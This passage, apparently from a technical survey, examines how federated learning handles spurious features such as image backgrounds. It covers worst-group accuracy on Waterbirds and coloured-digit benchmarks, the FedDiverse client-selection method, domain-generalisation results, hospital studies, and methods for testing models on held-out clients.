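A real federation is unlikely to meet all four conditions at once. In experiments that relax some of them, the effect ranges from no drop in accuracy to errors on almost every image in the worst-performing group.

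### Seven federated image datasets

In 2025, Németh and colleagues made seven datasets with 24 to 100 clients each. One uses coloured digits, one uses the Waterbirds photographs, and five use Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated pictures of dogs against different backgrounds. Every run in the main experiments lasted 200 rounds and started from MobileNet v2, a compact image network, with weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The server chose 9 clients per round, or 12 for the dataset with 100 clients.

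They measured worst-group accuracy on a shared test set where each label appears equally often with each colour or background. A model that used only the spurious feature would score 0% on this measure, so the results are not directly comparable with the 10% on the standard test client.

| Dataset | Global correlation | Smallest group's share of training data | Pooled training | FedAvg, random clients | FedAvg, FedDiverse |
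|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.16 | 13.3% | 93.2% | 87.6% | 91.0% |
| Dogs, background correlated with breed | 0.16 | 13.3% | 87.8% | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Dogs, one breed rarer | 0 | 13.3% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Dogs, one background rarer | 0.05 | 2.2% | 89.1% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| Dogs, four breeds | 0.37 | 2.3% | 85.9% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 1.2% | 55.1% | 31.7% | 46.5% |

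The last column uses FedDiverse, the researchers' own method for choosing clients. They tested the seventh dataset, which has 100 clients, only with a variant of FedAvg.

The coloured digits are much easier than the standard version because they appear to have no label noise. Each label comes directly from the digit, and the paper mentions no noise. With 25% noise in the test labels, a worst-group accuracy above 75% would also have been practically impossible. Shape can therefore predict every label, while colour agrees with the label on only 73% of the pooled training images. The 87.6% result shows that FedAvg can learn mainly shape under these conditions, but it doesn't show that FedAvg would do so on the standard benchmark.

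The lack of label noise can't be the whole explanation. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* describes no label noise either, and the colours in its data matched the label only slightly more often (80%). Yet ordinary federated training scored 0.19% on the worst group. The network of Németh and colleagues already had useful shape detectors, trained for twice as many rounds, and received updates from some clients where colour was random or reversed. The comparison does not show which of these differences mattered most.

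Waterbirds is the hardest dataset partly because the background predicts the type of bird so well. According to *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), 98.4% of the training birds on land are landbirds and 85.2% of those on water are waterbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 photographs show a waterbird on land. Two of the dog datasets have a smallest group almost as rare and still score above 80%, so rarity alone does not explain the low score on Waterbirds. Distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds is probably also harder than distinguishing a few breeds of dog.

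Federation seems to have made the problem worse, since pooled training scored 55.1% and FedAvg scored 31.7%. Most clients have only two photographs where the background does not match the bird, so local training does little to discourage the model from relying on the background. The comparison is not exact, because pooled training ran for 10 epochs under different settings.

Some of the shortfall may also come from slow training. Adding momentum at the server, which carries part of each update into the next round, raised FedAvg's score to 42.4%. Replacing MobileNet with the larger ResNet50 raised it to 60.0%, a bigger gain than any change to the algorithm achieved with MobileNet.

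### Choosing which clients take part

FedDiverse is designed to include clients with different kinds of data in every round. It estimates each client's mix of labels and backgrounds without needing background labels.

1. The federation runs one ordinary round of FedAvg.
2. Each client trains a deliberately biased copy of the model with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label and q is 0.3. Compared with log loss, this multiplies each example's gradient by p^q, so hard examples count for less and the copy learns the easiest pattern, which is often the background.
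3. The client treats the images that this copy classifies correctly as typical and the others as exceptions. It picks the class where the two sets are closest in size and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then uses this classifier to estimate the backgrounds in the other classes.
4. The client sends the server three scores between 0 and 1, for the imbalance between labels, the imbalance between backgrounds, and the correlation between label and background.
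5. In each round, the server picks a first client with a probability proportional to one of the scores, starting with the correlation. The second client is the one whose scores, treated as a vector, are least aligned with the first client's. The third is the one closest to perpendicular to both. The server repeats this until it has enough clients, and changes which score comes first.

Worst-group accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset and training algorithm tested, but many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. The gain on Waterbirds was clearly larger than that variation.

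Selection matters so much there because a few clients hold most of the photographs with unusual backgrounds. Five of the 30 clients hold 159 of the 184 landbirds on water and 31 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Nine clients chosen at random include 1.5 of these five on average, and about one round in seven includes none. In a simulation where the server knew every client's true scores, FedDiverse chose three of the five in every round. If all five took part alongside four typical clients, the share of photographs with an unusual background would rise from 5% to about 14%.

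Client selection is therefore another way of giving some clients more weight. Like the others, it would not help on the standard coloured digits, and it also depends on the unusual clients being available.

Choosing the clients with the highest loss is simpler than FedDiverse and can work as well when the unusual clients also have high losses. With server momentum, this rule scored 56.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 54.1% for FedDiverse. However, it requires new loss measurements every round, while FedDiverse needs its three scores only once. FedDiverse's estimates of those scores are rough. When Németh and colleagues gave the server the true scores, FedAvg's accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 46.5% to 50.6%.

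### Benchmarks with unseen domains

The combinations of bird and background in the Waterbirds test photographs also occur in training, though some are rare. Domain generalisation research instead tests models on domains, or whole sources of data, that are missing from the training data. *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (Bai, Bagchi and Inouye, 2023) compared 14 methods on seven datasets with 100 clients each. Its version of FedAvg used the Adam optimiser.

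They also calculated two ratios that help explain the results. The new-domain ratio is pooled training's score when it has no data from the test domain, divided by its score when it has some. The federation ratio is FedAvg's score divided by pooled training's score, both on new data from the *training* domains. The table gives results for federations where each client's data come from as few domains as possible.

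| Dataset | Task | Domain | New-domain ratio | Federation ratio | Pooled score | FedAvg score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Objects in pictures | Artistic style | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in tissue slides | Hospital | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | Blond hair in portraits | Gender | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| iWildCam | Animals in the wild | Camera | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
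| CivilComments | Malicious comments | Demographic group | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Py150 | Code completion | Code's author | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

The seventh dataset, handwriting from different people, has a new-domain ratio of 1.00, so it can't reveal a failure on new domains.

CelebA has the clearest spurious feature, gender. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training portraits show blond men, and 98% of the men are not blond. The scores are presumably worst-group accuracies, since one method scored 0.00, which would be almost impossible as an average. FedAvg's score fell to 0.61 even when every client had the same mix of men and women, so part of the loss comes from spreading the training over 100 clients. It fell further, to 0.45, when the portraits were divided among clients by gender, because a client with portraits only of men can do well by always answering "not blond".

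In that last setting, SCAFFOLD scored 0.80, close to pooled training, as expected from a method that corrects client drift. A version of agnostic federated learning that weights men and women instead of clients scored 0.83, while the gradient mask of Tenison and colleagues scored only 0.49. But none of these methods is reliable across datasets. On the animal photographs, agnostic federated learning scored 0.03 and the mask 0.09, both below FedAvg.

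The other large drops are weaker evidence about spurious features. On CivilComments, FedAvg performs about half as well as pooled training even on familiar domains, while pooled training performs almost as well on a new domain as on familiar ones. FedAvg's low score probably means that federated training had not converged. Both problems affect iWildCam. Pooled training loses more than half its score on unfamiliar cameras, perhaps because it uses the scenery at each camera to guess the species, and federation lowers the score further.

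Results can also depend heavily on which domain the researchers hold out. *FOOGD* (2024) trained networks on PACS without pre-training, and FedAvg's accuracy was 97.2% when paintings were held out, 91.0% for photographs, 62.6% for cartoons and 35.3% for sketches.

*Federated Deconfounding and Debiasing Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested FedAvg on unfamiliar backgrounds. Seven clients trained on photographs of ten kinds of animal or ten kinds of vehicle, and the test photographs showed each class against backgrounds missing from its training photographs. FedAvg scored between 44.4% and 63.3% in four versions of the experiment. Individual clients' models scored 8 to 15 points lower on average, so averaging the models removed some of their weaknesses.

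Their own method uses a pre-trained detector to find the object in each photograph, then pastes it onto backgrounds from the client's other photographs so that no background goes with only one label. It also aligns the clients' internal representations. Together, these changes raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. The pasted backgrounds alone raised it by 4 to 5 points in the two versions where the researchers tested this. Reliance on the background therefore explains some of FedAvg's errors, but the paper doesn't report accuracy on familiar backgrounds, which is needed to tell how many.

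### Results from hospitals

The Camelyon17 result is encouraging for medicine because FedAvg scored 0.95 on slides from a hospital that took no part in training. However, Bai and colleagues split the slides of only three hospitals into their 100 clients.

*Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* also tested models at health facilities outside the federation, where its two federated models did better than a model trained on the pooled data. The researchers suggest that averaging makes the model less likely to overfit to the training facilities. That would fit case (b) or the version of case (c) where other clients have counterexamples, but the researchers did not identify any feature that the pooled model had misused.

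In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, each of two hospitals' models performed worse at the other hospital. For predicting a long stay in intensive care, the first hospital's model had an AUC of 0.90 on its own patients and 0.82 at the second hospital, while the second hospital's model fell from 0.89 to 0.79. A federated model trained with SCAFFOLD had an AUC of 0.90 at the first hospital and 0.87 at the second. Both hospitals took part in its training, so these scores don't measure how it would perform at a third.

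None of these hospital studies found anything like the collapse on coloured digits. But a model can still rely heavily on a spurious feature and have a good average at a few new sites, if the feature happens to predict the same thing there. Zech and colleagues needed a controlled experiment to show how much their pneumonia network relied on such features.

### Pre-trained vision and language models

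Pre-training was not enough to solve the problem for CLIP, though it should help in theory. *StarFT* (2025) reports a 61-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for CLIP models used without further training. Fine-tuning designed to reduce reliance on spurious features narrowed the gap to 50 points.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) shows that such models nevertheless contain the information they need. A large version of CLIP scored 85.8% on average but only 25.4% on the worst group, even though its text prompts described the possible combinations of bird and background. Training with labels for the four groups raised the worst-group score to 90.8%. The model could evidently recognise the birds, but it needed training data that discouraged it from using the background.

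Neither experiment was federated. *FedMVP* (2025) tunes the prompts of a CLIP model across federated clients and tests it on a domain that no client has. It warns that poor tuning can overfit the training domains and reduce accuracy on new ones. FedAvg carries a similar risk, but accuracy on a new domain doesn't show which features the model relies on. A pre-trained model would probably learn to use the background if backgrounds suggested the same labels on every client, but confirming this would require a fine-tuning experiment that varies that correlation.

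Bai and colleagues' federated language experiments used DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and CodeGPT. The drop they found on CivilComments may have little to do with spurious features, as explained above. The problem is also harder to measure in larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, points out that the usual test, training a model on deliberately unbalanced data, does not suit models that are already pre-trained.

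### What ordinary evaluation measures

Each client usually tests a federated model on its own held-out data, which have the same correlations as its training data. On the standard coloured digits, a colour-only model would score 85% on this test and a shape-only model 75%, so the test would favour the model that fails on the reversed client.

Pooled training has the same problem. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models chosen by ordinary validation accuracy relied strongly on the planted feature. When that feature was simple, such as background brightness, they used almost nothing else.

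In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues define two gaps. The out-of-sample gap is the difference between a model's loss on the training data and its expected loss on new data from the same clients. The participation gap is the difference between that expected loss and the expected loss on data from clients that took no part in training. The authors measure both by setting aside some of the clients, for example 20%, and then some of the data on each remaining client.

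| Dataset | Training data | New data, same clients | New clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Handwritten digits and letters | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| Shakespeare, next character | 58.8% | 56.5% | 56.2% |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% |

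The participation gap is at most 3 points here, compared with about 75 points on the coloured digits, mainly because the new clients come from the same population as the training clients. Holding out clients at random tests whether the model works for the rest of that population, but not whether it works for a kind of client that is rare or missing. If 10% of hospitals have reversed correlations, a random set of five held-out hospitals has only a 41% chance of including any of them.

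The way researchers create artificial clients can also hide the gap. A common method gives each client a different mix of labels but draws the images for each label from the same pool. Yuan and colleagues found almost no participation gap in federations built this way, but a clear gap when they grouped handwriting by writer. The method is especially unsuitable for studying spurious features because, apart from chance, each label has the same mix of colours or backgrounds on every client. Held-out clients then don't reveal the failure, because their labels and backgrounds are related in the same way as on the training clients.

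### Checking a federated model

The most direct check is to test the model on clients that were kept out of training and chosen because they differ from the training clients, for example in scanner make or country. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* describes a challenge designed to test brain-tumour models on real scans from many clinical sites. Such tests are still uncommon in this field. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reports that only 18.8% of the studies it examined tested their models on external data, and that those models typically scored lower there than on internal data.

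Holding out one set of clients for choosing settings and another for the final test also helps. *FedUDG* (2026) tests on each PACS domain in turn while excluding it from training, but its validation data come from the participating clients. Bai and colleagues found that validation on a held-out domain usually selected a better model. They recommend it unless there are only two or three training domains, when losing one would harm training too much.

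The results should include accuracy on the worst clients as well as the average. A model that scores 85% on nineteen held-out clients and 10% on the twentieth still averages above 81%. Yuan and colleagues found a longer tail of low accuracies among new clients than among participating ones, and they recommend reporting percentiles.

Worst-group accuracy can reveal the problem without a held-out client if someone has labelled the suspected feature in the test data. If a model misclassified every waterbird on land, it would lose only 1.2 percentage points of average accuracy on data with the same mix as the Waterbirds training set, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. A client with one such photograph can't measure this alone, but each client can count its examples and correct answers in each group. The server can then compute worst-group accuracy from the totals alone, which secure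 aggregation can provide.

Each group must be large enough to give a useful estimate of accuracy. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, which gives a standard error of almost 4 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. The estimate should also come from data the model has not trained on. In the reproducibility study, models often scored 100% on rare groups in the training set because they had memorised the examples, but did poorly on the same groups in the test set.

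A third check changes the suspected feature and leaves the rest of the input alone. For coloured digits, a client could swap red and green in each image and count how many predictions change. None would change if the model used only shape, and all would change if it used only colour. For photographs, *GRIT* makes copies of Waterbirds images with the opposite background and uses the pairs for training, but they would work equally well as a test.

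Qi and colleagues also masked the object, leaving only the background. FedAvg's model still confidently predicted "dog" from grass alone and "cow" from a river alone. It also classified a cat on grass as a dog, because the only animals on grass in its training data were dogs. A model trained with the pasted backgrounds spread its predictions from a background alone much more evenly over the classes.

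Clients can run such tests on their own data and send the server only the counts. But someone must first suspect the feature, and some features are hard to change in isolation. Covering a hospital's metal token in an X-ray is easy, but a scanner may affect the whole image. An edit can also change a model's prediction simply because the image looks unusual, so a fair test needs a comparison, such as covering an area of the same size without a token.
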